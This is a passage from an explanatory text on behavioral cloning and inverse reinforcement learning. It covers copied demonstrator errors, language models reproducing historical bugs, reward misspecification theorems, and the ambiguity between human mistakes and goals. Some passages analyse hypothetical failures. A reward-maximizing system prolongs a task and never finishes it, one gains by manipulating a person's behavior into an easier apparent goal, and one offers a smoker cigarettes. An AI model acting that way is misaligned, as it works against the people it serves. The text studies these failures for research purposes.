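Demonstrators can be consistent without all using the same solution. In another of their tests, participants demonstrated routes to the left and right of an obstacle. The clones used both routes, and those trained by the guided group were more successful on each. But a clone trained to output a single path that minimizes the squared error learns the average of the demonstrated paths, which may run straight into the obstacle. Sampling a path or choosing the most likely one would avoid this.

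Successful demonstrations can also contain harmful actions. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) trained clones on simulated recordings of a robot placing objects in a basket. The demonstrator was another robot policy, which the researchers disturbed with pushes, shaking and early releases. Of the successful recordings they used, 57% to 58% included a collision, drop, retry or other flaw. With the smallest amount of data, clones trained on these recordings caused harm in 40.1% of runs, compared with 31.9% for clones trained on the cleanest recordings.

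That leaves about 8 percentage points that could come from the messier data, and most of the harm would have occurred anyway. With four times as much data, the difference shrank to about 2 points, perhaps because the disturbances were brief and random and more examples helped the clones average them out. More examples would not average out a mistake the demonstrator made every time, such as knocking over the same cup.

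### Buggy code

Programmers' mistakes are easier to identify because a later version of the code often corrects them. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 known bugs from open-source Java projects and asked seven language models to continue the code from just before each faulty line. They then checked whether the line each model wrote was closer to the original bug or to the fix.

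On average, each model produced 151 lines closer to the fix and 149 closer to the bug. The rest resembled neither. In one case, a programmer had meant to read the outline of a second shape but had typed the name of the first shape again, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. 152 of GPT-4o's buggy answers (82.6%) matched the historical bug exactly.

Lowering the temperature didn't help. Among GPT-4o's answers that resembled either the bug or the fix, 49.3% were closer to the fix at a temperature of 0.1 and 51.0% at a temperature of 1. Voting among the seven models didn't help much either. Both methods should remove many scattered minority errors, so these results suggest that the bug was the most likely answer for some lines and the fix for others, and that the models often shared the same errors.

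Some of this was memorization, since the older projects had been public for years and both the bugs and the fixes were probably in the models' training data. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to have been in that data. The share of GPT-4o's buggy answers that were exact copies fell to about a fifth, but the overall balance hardly changed, with 28.5% of its answers closer to the fix and 29.9% closer to the bug.

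The researchers compared text without running the code, so an answer that looked like the bug might have worked. They also chose lines that a programmer had already gotten wrong, which may be hard for anyone. The even split therefore doesn't mean that half of all the code these models wrote was buggy.

Bugs in the prompt can also make a model's answer worse. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and careless code may be a sign that more will follow. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding one potential bug to the code in the prompt cut CodeGen-2B-mono's test pass rate by more than half. This doesn't prove that the model was imitating a careless programmer, because it had to work around the bug to pass the tests, which is harder than continuing correct code.

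These results are now mostly out of date. The newest model Guo and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, which gave 192 answers closer to the fix and 178 closer to the bug. Its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so training beyond cloning had not removed the problem by then. Models from late 2026 are far better at programming, and the old ratio is weak evidence of how often they copy bugs.

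### How to diagnose copied errors

The quickest check is to run the clone twice, once sampling its actions and once always taking the most likely one, and compare the results in each kind of situation. If the most likely action does better, the clone has probably copied scattered minority errors, and lowering the temperature will help. If it does worse, the most common action is probably a mistake. If there is no overall difference, the clone may be nearly certain of its actions, or gains in some situations may be canceling losses in others, as they apparently did with the buggy code.

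This comparison needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the demonstrator. Suppose an engineer instead measures how often the clone agrees with the worker on new evenings. A clone that samples its actions agrees 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always buys a doughnut agrees 80% of the time. Always buying a doughnut scores higher even if every doughnut is a mistake.

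The next step is to split the data by demonstrator. Eighty doughnuts and 20 salads could come from one inconsistent worker, or from four workers who always buy doughnuts and one who always buys salad. A clone trained on the pooled data would be the same in both cases, but training a separate clone for each worker would reveal the difference. Each clone should get the same number of demonstrations, as in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues, so that a shortage of data isn't mistaken for a demonstrator's lack of skill. If one person's clone does much worse, the problem is probably in that person's demonstrations. If all the clones fail in the same situations, the demonstrators may share an error, or the clones may lack an input they need.

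Judging demonstrations by eye, without training a clone on them, is risky. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that demonstrations people rated lower sometimes produced more successful clones. The ranking can also change with the clone's inputs. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), one set of novice demonstrations was the worst of three when the clone received a cloud of points from the scene (46.3% success) but the best when it received a few key points on the robot's hand (57.3%).

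Errors that demonstrators share are the hardest to find, because comparing demonstrators reveals only where they disagree. A good way to find them is to check the clone's high-confidence actions against an outside standard, such as Stockfish for chess or later fixes for old code. For robots, Navasardyan and colleagues detected harm using contact forces and object positions from the simulator. Judging harm from video is still unreliable. In their tests on recordings of real robots, the best AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly classified more than 93% of the harmless clips but only 34.1% of those with severe harm.

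The snack record has no such standard. An engineer could run the clone both ways, but couldn't tell which result is worse without knowing what the worker wanted.

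## How an inferred reward degrades when the demonstrator makes mistakes

With IRL, an engineer can at least infer a ranking of what the worker wanted in the evenings, with doughnuts above salad. That ranking is right if the 20 salads were mistakes, and a system that maximizes the inferred reward will then make no mistakes itself. But if the 80 doughnuts were the mistakes, the ranking is backwards, and the system will choose wrongly every evening, like the clone that always takes its most likely action.

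A Boltzmann planner allows for random errors, which average out over more recordings. But it cannot represent an error that favors the same bad action every time, so the search for a reward can only fit that error as a preference.

More data then makes the wrong answer more certain. Suppose a Bayesian system starts by treating every difference in reward as equally likely. If the worker chooses a doughnut on 8 of 10 evenings, the system assigns a 98% probability to the worker preferring doughnuts. If the worker chooses one on 80 of 100 evenings, the probability assigned to the opposite preference is less than one in a million.

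### A diner gives in to temptation

Evans and colleagues illustrated systematic error with a diner named Alice. She walks the same grid of streets as Beth, who took a long route to the vegetarian café. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, where she goes in and eats.

Alice discounts the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value, so its value drops steeply at first and slowly after that. She might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, whereas Beth, who has similar preferences, foresees that she will change hers.

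For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 7. The café is 7 steps from where she starts, and she passes a doughnut shop after 5 steps. A second doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start in another direction. At the start, the café is worth 7/8 = 0.88 to her, the nearer doughnut shop 4/5 = 0.80, and the one on the way 4/6 = 0.67, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the shop on the way, the doughnut is worth its full 4, while the café, still two steps away, is worth only 7/3 = 2.33.

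A Boltzmann planner without this kind of discounting can't fully explain Alice's walk. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. The search therefore has to treat part of her route as noise.

Evans and colleagues also considered three trips by one diner, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise, but their own model, which allowed for temptation, gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought the diner preferred the café. Both margins are thin, and the researchers had made up the trips and used people's judgments as the standard, so there was no true preference to check against.

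In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar error over time. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only adds a small penalty. After six days of delay, a model that assumed optimal choices plus random noise assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing was worth less to her than the work it took. When she did the task, the model attributed her whole record to noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned that hypothesis a high probability.

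### Which wrong planners still give a usable reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the common planners tolerate. In their setup, the demonstrator turns the true reward R* into a policy by some process g, while the engineer assumes a process f. With unlimited data, the search finds a reward R̂ for which

f(R̂) = g(R*).

Even if f and g differ, R̂ may still be good enough. For some purposes, it only needs to have the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order as R*.

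Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann planner is guaranteed to recover the optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator chooses the best action most often in every situation. If several actions tie for best, the demonstrator must choose them equally often. A Boltzmann planner gives better actions higher probabilities, so the search ranks actions by how often the demonstrator chooses them. It doesn't matter why the demonstrator chooses the best action most often.

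This is also the condition under which a clone that always takes its most likely action makes no mistakes. The chess player whose blunders are spread over six bad moves meets it, but Alice at the door of the doughnut shop doesn't. So if the reward is unrestricted, Boltzmann IRL removes the same mistakes in the demonstration environment as lowering a clone's temperature to near zero.

The stricter test is to rank all policies correctly, which the Boltzmann planner does only if the engineer's sole error is about β. Suppose the worker's true rewards are 3 for a salad, 2 for an apple and 0 for a doughnut, but the worker chooses salad 50% of the time, a doughnut 40% and an apple 10%. IRL correctly identifies the salad as best but ranks the doughnut above the apple, so the system will buy a doughnut when the salads have sold out.

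Other planner models are less robust to misspecification. An engineer who assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee under any misspecification. With the soft planner used in maximum-entropy IRL, the inferred reward preserves the ranking of policies if the engineer misjudges only how much weight the planner gives to randomness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from 2024, restates both results for the Boltzmann planner.

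### How small errors become large ones

All of these planners also need the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nearly correct values don't always lead to a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies identically, to 1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other. However small the error in the discount factor, for some true rewards the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away.

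For example, a worker can walk home or rent a bike, which requires a deposit of 1,000 that is returned the next day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, going without the money for a day costs the worker 10. If the worker rents the bike half the time, the ride must be worth 10 more than walking. An engineer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 will calculate a cost of 20 and infer that the ride is worth 20 more than walking. With a deposit of 100,000, the same error would shift the inferred value by 1,000.

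This is another example of potential-based shaping. The loss and the later gain nearly cancel, leaving a difference that depends on the discount factor. Mistaken transition probabilities cause the same problem. If the engineer overlooks a 1% chance that the shop will keep the deposit of 1,000, the inferred value of the ride will be off by about 10.

Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny changes in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A worker who buys doughnuts 50.1% of the time appears to prefer them, while one who buys them 49.9% of the time appears to prefer salad. On their scale, these two rewards are as far apart as possible. The scale ignores the strength of a preference, so it exaggerates the practical danger if both workers barely care which snack they get. But if a worker is very erratic, a nearly even split can hide a strong preference. Skalse and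 Abate acknowledge that their measure is demanding and that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of these problems.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, came to a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recordings and any assumed human model, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest error possible.

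In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the search has to infer whether the person likes low or high numbers. The person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues numbers in a range next to 1 so narrow that the error hardly changes their overall policy. But if the only recorded choice falls inside that range, the search infers that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur exactly where the recorded actions are.

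They then gave conditions that rule such cases out. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ the search's estimate of them. Let D be the gap between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities in the situations the demonstrator visits. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D.

Halving the gap in the human model therefore halves the bound on the expected squared error. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person switch away from it. Even sensible planning can violate this assumption. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a walker on a small grid does best by going up when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is in between.

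The bound can also be too loose to help. For a person who cares less about the future than the model assumes, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̂ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 167. For comparison, a model that predicted an even split on the snack buyer's evenings would have a gap of only 0.19.

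### Tests with simulated and real people

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the inferred rewards were more accurate than these worst cases suggest. A simulated demonstrator in a small grid world could cross an area with lava pools to reach a distant goal, or stop at a nearer place with a smaller reward. The search had to infer the goal's reward from the demonstrator's behavior. The researchers made the demonstrator either shortsighted or prone to underestimate its chance of slipping, which was 30% on each move. In both cases, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

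The researchers got similar results in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The task was to infer the pad's position from the flights of demonstrators who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

Ten real people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled recordings to stand in for the human demonstrator. They then started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the clone's policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model came closer to the clone.

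This is encouraging, but every improved model in that test was partly a copy of the demonstrator, whereas an engineer's revised model of human behavior could be wrong in a new way. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need a wide choice of rewards, so that large gains and losses can nearly cancel. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that two rewards can have similar numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible because they apply to different conditions. An engineer with a few well-chosen features is closer to the conditions Hong and colleagues tested, while one who lets a neural network represent any reward is closer to those in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

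### Misjudging how rational the demonstrator is

With unlimited data, a wrong value of β is the only misspecification of a Boltzmann planner that is guaranteed to leave its ranking of policies intact. The guarantee doesn't extend to a system that weighs the inferred reward against a separately set penalty, as in the example of the detour for a doughnut.

If an engineer assumes too high a β and has little data, the system will overreact to single choices. Suppose the system starts by assigning equal probability to the doughnut being better by 1 and the salad being better by 1, and the worker then buys one doughnut. The system will raise the probability that the doughnut is better to 73% if it assumes β = 1, and to 99% if it assumes β = 5. If the worker's true β is 1 and the salad is better, the worker will still buy the doughnut 27% of the time, and the system that assumes β = 5 will then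 assign 99% probability to the wrong answer.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters if the learner assumes the wrong β. They simulated grid-world demonstrators with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior, and ran their IRL method on each demonstrator assuming each of the four values. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

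The result covers one IRL method and demonstrators who were Boltzmann-rational, so all their errors were random. It doesn't cover an error like Alice's. Underestimating β also makes the inferred differences in reward larger, so an engineer who plans to add separate costs or safety penalties can't assume a low β is cautious.

### What mistakes can reveal

Hong and colleagues report that Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality* (2021) that irrational behavior can be better than optimal behavior for inferring a reward, if the engineer knows what kind of irrationality it is.

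Alice's walk shows how this could happen. Suppose we know how she discounts and that a doughnut is worth 4 to her. She set off for the café instead of the nearer doughnut shop, so the café's value divided by 8 must be more than 4/5, and the café must be worth more than 6.4. She gave in at the door of the other doughnut shop, so the café's value divided by 3 must be less than 4, and the café must be worth less than 12. If an optimal diner with no discounting had walked to the café, we would know only that it was worth more than 4. But the range of 6.4 to 12 depends on the assumption about Alice's discounting being correct.

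Uncertainty can help for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one type of mistake against another, such as a doctor weighing the risk of missing a disease against that of treating a healthy patient. Almost any doctor would decide an obvious case the same way, so borderline cases reveal much more about how a particular doctor weighs the two mistakes. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make the person's tradeoff easier to identify, and can make it possible to identify the tradeoff exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

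Some errors fade as the demonstrator learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many types of film before discovering that they like thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. An observer who treats the person's latest choice as the best one will then do almost as well as the person. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person likes everything else, because someone who settles on thrillers may reveal nothing about whether they prefer comedies to westerns. The researchers prove that if the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, an observer can also estimate the other values from the frequencies of past choices, given the person's β and the sum of the rewards.

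### Why the damage can exceed a clone's

A clone that reproduces the demonstrator's policy loses about as much reward as the demonstrator does. An IRL system can lose more or less than the demonstrator, because it searches for the behavior that scores highest under the inferred reward, even if no demonstrator showed it.

If the inferred reward is off by at most η for every action in every situation, then with a discount factor of γ, the system can misjudge the total reward of any policy by at most η/(1 − γ). In the worst case, it overrates its own policy by that much and underrates the best one by the same amount, so its regret is at most 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2.

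The bound requires the error to be small everywhere, including in situations the demonstrator never reached, where the recordings provide little evidence. The search is also likely to end up where the inferred reward is too high, since those situations look best. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments magnify small reward errors, so they could not bound how badly a system would perform without knowing where it would operate.

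Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An IRL system might wrongly infer that this person enjoys boring tasks. An accurate clone of the person would still reach the goal on day 100. A system that maximized the wrong reward would have a reason to prolong the tasks and ignore a shortcut. If finishing the project ended the tasks, it would also have a reason never to finish.

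### Finding the misspecification

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an engineer can easily misjudge what a person could do, what they knew, and what they were planning. If a model includes an action that the person couldn't actually take, it may infer that they were avoiding it. If it doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that a person who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys doing so.

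Long-term plans are especially hard to infer from the data companies usually have. A website might record a student reading course notes every day but not the exam she passed or the job she got as a result. Records also tend to cover many people for a short time each, so an engineer can't tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

Predictive accuracy is a weak check on an inferred reward. In the 99-day example, a model in which the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors in how the tasks lead to it could score lower. Steinhardt and Evans accept that finer details, such as which tasks the person chose, might favor the right model, but they note that in language modeling, methods that treated text as a simple sequence predicted it better than methods built on grammar.

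One suggestion is to identify the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focus on getting those right. In the 99-day example, an engineer could look at what the person does on day 100, or on any day when a shortcut becomes available. For the snack buyer, a useful test would be an evening when getting a doughnut required a long walk.

An inferred reward may predict behavior well in new situations and still misrepresent what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A reward function that assigns high value to smoking would predict that correctly, and an assistant built on it might offer him cigarettes. They suggest giving more weight to choices people made after spending time on them, taking advice or trying the alternatives, but they consider it an unsolved problem to turn this into a reliable algorithm.

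An engineer can test how much the result depends on the modeling assumptions without collecting more data. This involves repeating the inference with slightly different discount factors, transition probabilities and values of β, and with a planner that models a demonstrator who gives in to temptation. If changing the discount factor by 0.01 leads to a different policy, the recordings are not enough to determine what the system should do.

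The engineer can also simulate demonstrators with a known reward and a plausible bias, as Hong and colleagues did, and test whether the search recovers that reward. As with a clone, the engineer can check the demonstrator's most frequent actions against an outside standard. If some of those actions are wrong, Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann planner fails, and more recordings from the same person won't fix the problem.

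Finally, the engineer can run the optimized policy in a simulator and list the actions it takes that no demonstrator took. Some may be improvements, such as a faster route. Someone has to review the rest before the system takes them, because the recordings contain no direct evidence that anyone wanted them.

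## How to tell the demonstrator's mistakes from the demonstrator's goals

To build a system that chooses snacks better than the worker does, an engineer has to decide which of the worker's 200 choices were mistakes. The engineer can't determine this by recording more purchases of the same kind or by predicting more accurately what the worker buys.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano imagines giving an engineer a complete table of human behavior, which contains everything a clone could learn. A system that follows the table will do what the person would do, including the mistakes. He writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther."

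That is good enough to match an expert. To do better, the system needs a model of the expert's mistakes to determine where to follow the table and where to depart from it. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

The usual way of training a model doesn't help to find the right error model, because it rewards accurate predictions. Two error models that predict the same actions get the same score even if they label different actions as mistakes. Christiano also doubts that human error is any easier to describe than all of human behavior. Our decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing might be "reproductive success", which is not what people mean when they talk about what they want. He thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was never well defined.

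### Two accounts of the same purchases

The snack record shows the problem on a small scale. Let d be the extra reward the worker really gets from a doughnut compared with a salad. Let b be a bias that makes the doughnut more tempting at the moment of choice without making it any better. For a Boltzmann planner with β = 1,

log(probability of doughnut / probability of salad) = d + b.

As before, d + b must equal 1.39 to match the evening purchases and −2.20 to match the morning ones. Here are two ways to satisfy both conditions:

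| | Temptation account | Ordering-error account |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker prefers | Salad, by 2.20 | Doughnut, by 1.39 |
| Bias in the evening | Adds 3.58 to the doughnut | None |
| Bias in the morning | None | Subtracts 3.58 from the doughnut |
| Predicted doughnuts in the evening | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted doughnuts in the morning | 10% | 10% |
| What the system should buy | Always salad | Always a doughnut |

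In the temptation account, the worker orders sensibly in the morning and gives in to a doughnut at the counter. In the ordering-error account, the worker isn't hungry in the morning and forgets how good a doughnut will be later, or orders what a sensible person is supposed to eat. Read and van Leeuwen's finding that hunger affects people's advance choices is consistent with both accounts, because hunger may distort the evening choices or its absence may distort the morning ones.

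Infinitely many other accounts are possible, because any value of d works if we adjust the two biases to match. The worker's wants might also change during the day, in which case neither set of choices is mistaken.

A system that misjudges the worker's goal can lose more reward than one that copies the worker. If the temptation account is true, the worker's 90 doughnuts lose a total reward of 198, while always buying doughnuts would lose 439 over the same 200 choices. If the ordering-error account is true, the worker's 110 salads lose 152, while always buying salad would lose 277. A clone that samples from the worker's probabilities loses about as much as the worker in each case. For an engineer who thought the two accounts equally likely, always buying salad would have the lowest expected loss, at 139 compared with 175 for the clone. But the clone would lose about 198 in its worst case,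 compared with 277 for always buying salad.

### Any goal can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function R and any policy π, some planner maps R to π, so the snack buyer is not a special case.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to that policy. This is true by the definition of "can produce". Together, the two halves mean that behavior alone rules out no reward function, only the planners that could never have produced that behavior.

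This ambiguity is much wider than the one that remains when we know the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result that a soft planner's behavior determines the reward up to potential-based shaping if we know the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Potential-based shaping is the kind of change that caused the problem in the bakery example. If we know the planner, watching the person in other environments can narrow the reward down further, but it may not help if we don't.

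Even an engineer who knows how a person plans may not learn enough about what the person wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) considered people who discount the future hyperbolically, like the diner who gave in at the doughnut shop. They proved that IRL generally can't infer enough about such a person's reward to identify the best policy.

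Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much this ignorance can cost. Take any policy the system might follow, and let V be its expected total reward under some reward function R. Reversing the sign of R turns V into −V and swaps the best and worst policies. The regret under R plus the regret under −R is therefore

(best − V) + (V − worst) = best − worst,

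where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get under R. At least one of the two regrets must be half of this difference or more. If we choose the R for which the difference is largest, it follows that no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the maximum. With two snacks, a system that buys each of them half the time reaches this limit, and it can't do better without an assumption about which one the worker prefers.

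### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They give three combinations of a planner and a reward that fit any person's behavior perfectly and are useless or harmful as accounts of what the person wants:

| Planner | Reward | What a system maximizing this reward would do |
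|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs the person's policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoid doing what the person does |

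The greedy pair resembles the log-policy reward, which makes a soft planner reproduce a cloned policy. Suppose a more consistent worker always buys a doughnut in the evening and a salad in the morning. A system that maximized the anti-greedy pair's reward would buy a salad in the evening and a doughnut in the morning.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Let (p, R) be any planner and reward that fit the person's behavior, including the true ones. A program that produces this pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the policy π. Another few instructions turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. So for each of them,

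K(pair in the table) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the added instructions. This holds for every pair that fits, so the three pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation possible.

By the same reasoning, every sensible explanation (p, R) has an exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then plans as p does. The pair (−p, −R) reverses the sign twice, so it produces the same behavior as (p, R), and its program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues their goals fairly well from someone who wants the opposite and is very bad at getting it.

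### How far the result reaches

The proof shows that the useless explanations are about as simple as any. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true one is more complicated. They argue that a full account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and participants in another changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

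These arguments are weaker than the proof. An account of someone's goals and biases contains more information than a list of their actions, but the shortest program for producing the actions might still work by computing the goals and biases. The true account would then be among the simplest. The conjecture's reasoning would also imply that simplicity is no guide to the real laws of physics, because a "law" that lists everything that happens fits the evidence as well as the real laws do. Few physicists accept that conclusion. But physics may really work by simple laws, whereas a brain may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a planner and a reward. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one.

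The result also depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, the true explanation is the shortest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the instructions used in the proof are short, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This dependence does little to weaken the result, because to design a language that favors the true explanation, someone would already have to know or assume that explanation.

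Other measures of simplicity have a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that taking a program's running time into account doesn't remove it. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

The theorem covers only what we can learn from behavior, so looking inside the person might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player holds a full house and stays in the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that her opponent's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she stays in when her chance of winning is above one half or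 below it. But we would have to know which variable represented her chance of winning, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

Ambiguity about goals is more dangerous when the system can influence the person. If the worker buys more doughnuts after seeing an advertisement, it may have told them about something they like, or it may have manipulated them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that gives even a small probability to the first explanation can expect to gain by changing the person's behavior, as long as the new apparent goal is easy enough to satisfy and doesn't conflict much with the old one.

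Finally, the result allows for what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These concern what people want or what counts as rational, and observation alone can't supply them. One example is the assumption that people's advance choices show what they really want, which would favor the temptation account of the snacks. If the engineer asks the worker instead, the answer is one more piece of behavior, and the engineer has to assume that it is a better guide to what the worker wants than the purchases are. It may not be, because people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

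### Learning the planner from known rewards

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Armstrong and Mindermann's setting as one in which a system learns the reward and the model of behavior together from a single stream of data. Researchers have tried several ways to add information. The most direct is to watch people pursue known goals, work out what mistakes they make, and correct for those mistakes when the goal is unknown.

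*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. One demonstrator was optimal, one was shortsighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were prone to temptation, which only one of them foresaw. Each also had a version that chose with Boltzmann randomness, for 12 in all.

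The researchers represented the planner as a neural network whose structure imitates the steps of an ordinary planning algorithm. In one method, they trained the network to imitate a demonstrator's planning in 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. In another, they knew none of the rewards, so they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior. That method assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal.

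A perfect planner used the inferred rewards, and the table shows what share of the highest possible reward it collected, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| What the method assumed or knew | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The rewards in 7,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
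| None of these | 2.6% |

We would expect the last row from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The network and the rewards together reproduced the behavior, but the rewards were close to arbitrary, and optimizing an arbitrary reward earns about zero true reward on average in these mazes.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but all five methods used the neural network, which only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behavior, the exact planner scored 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner also did better on all five demonstrators that had a bias but no randomness, even though it modeled none of their biases. A shortsighted or overconfident demonstrator often still ends up at the best square, so assuming optimality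 is enough to find it. But on the demonstrator that was Boltzmann-random and had no other bias, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the learned one 91.4%.

Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than assuming near-optimality, because known rewards provide real evidence about the demonstrator's biases. He had also come to mostly agree that a Boltzmann planner is a reasonable default, although it treats systematic mistakes as preferences.

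Known rewards are hard to find outside a simulator. Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets. If someone wants the prize at all, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. An experimenter could then measure how people's choices depart from a known goal. But the method also assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who is patient when choosing lottery tickets might be impulsive about food.

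### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used the same kind of data without learning a planner. They trained a network to predict the reward of a state from that state and examples of someone's behavior, minimizing the squared difference between predicted and true rewards across many tasks. The method doesn't require an explanation of why the person behaved as they did, as long as the behavior contains some clue to the goal.

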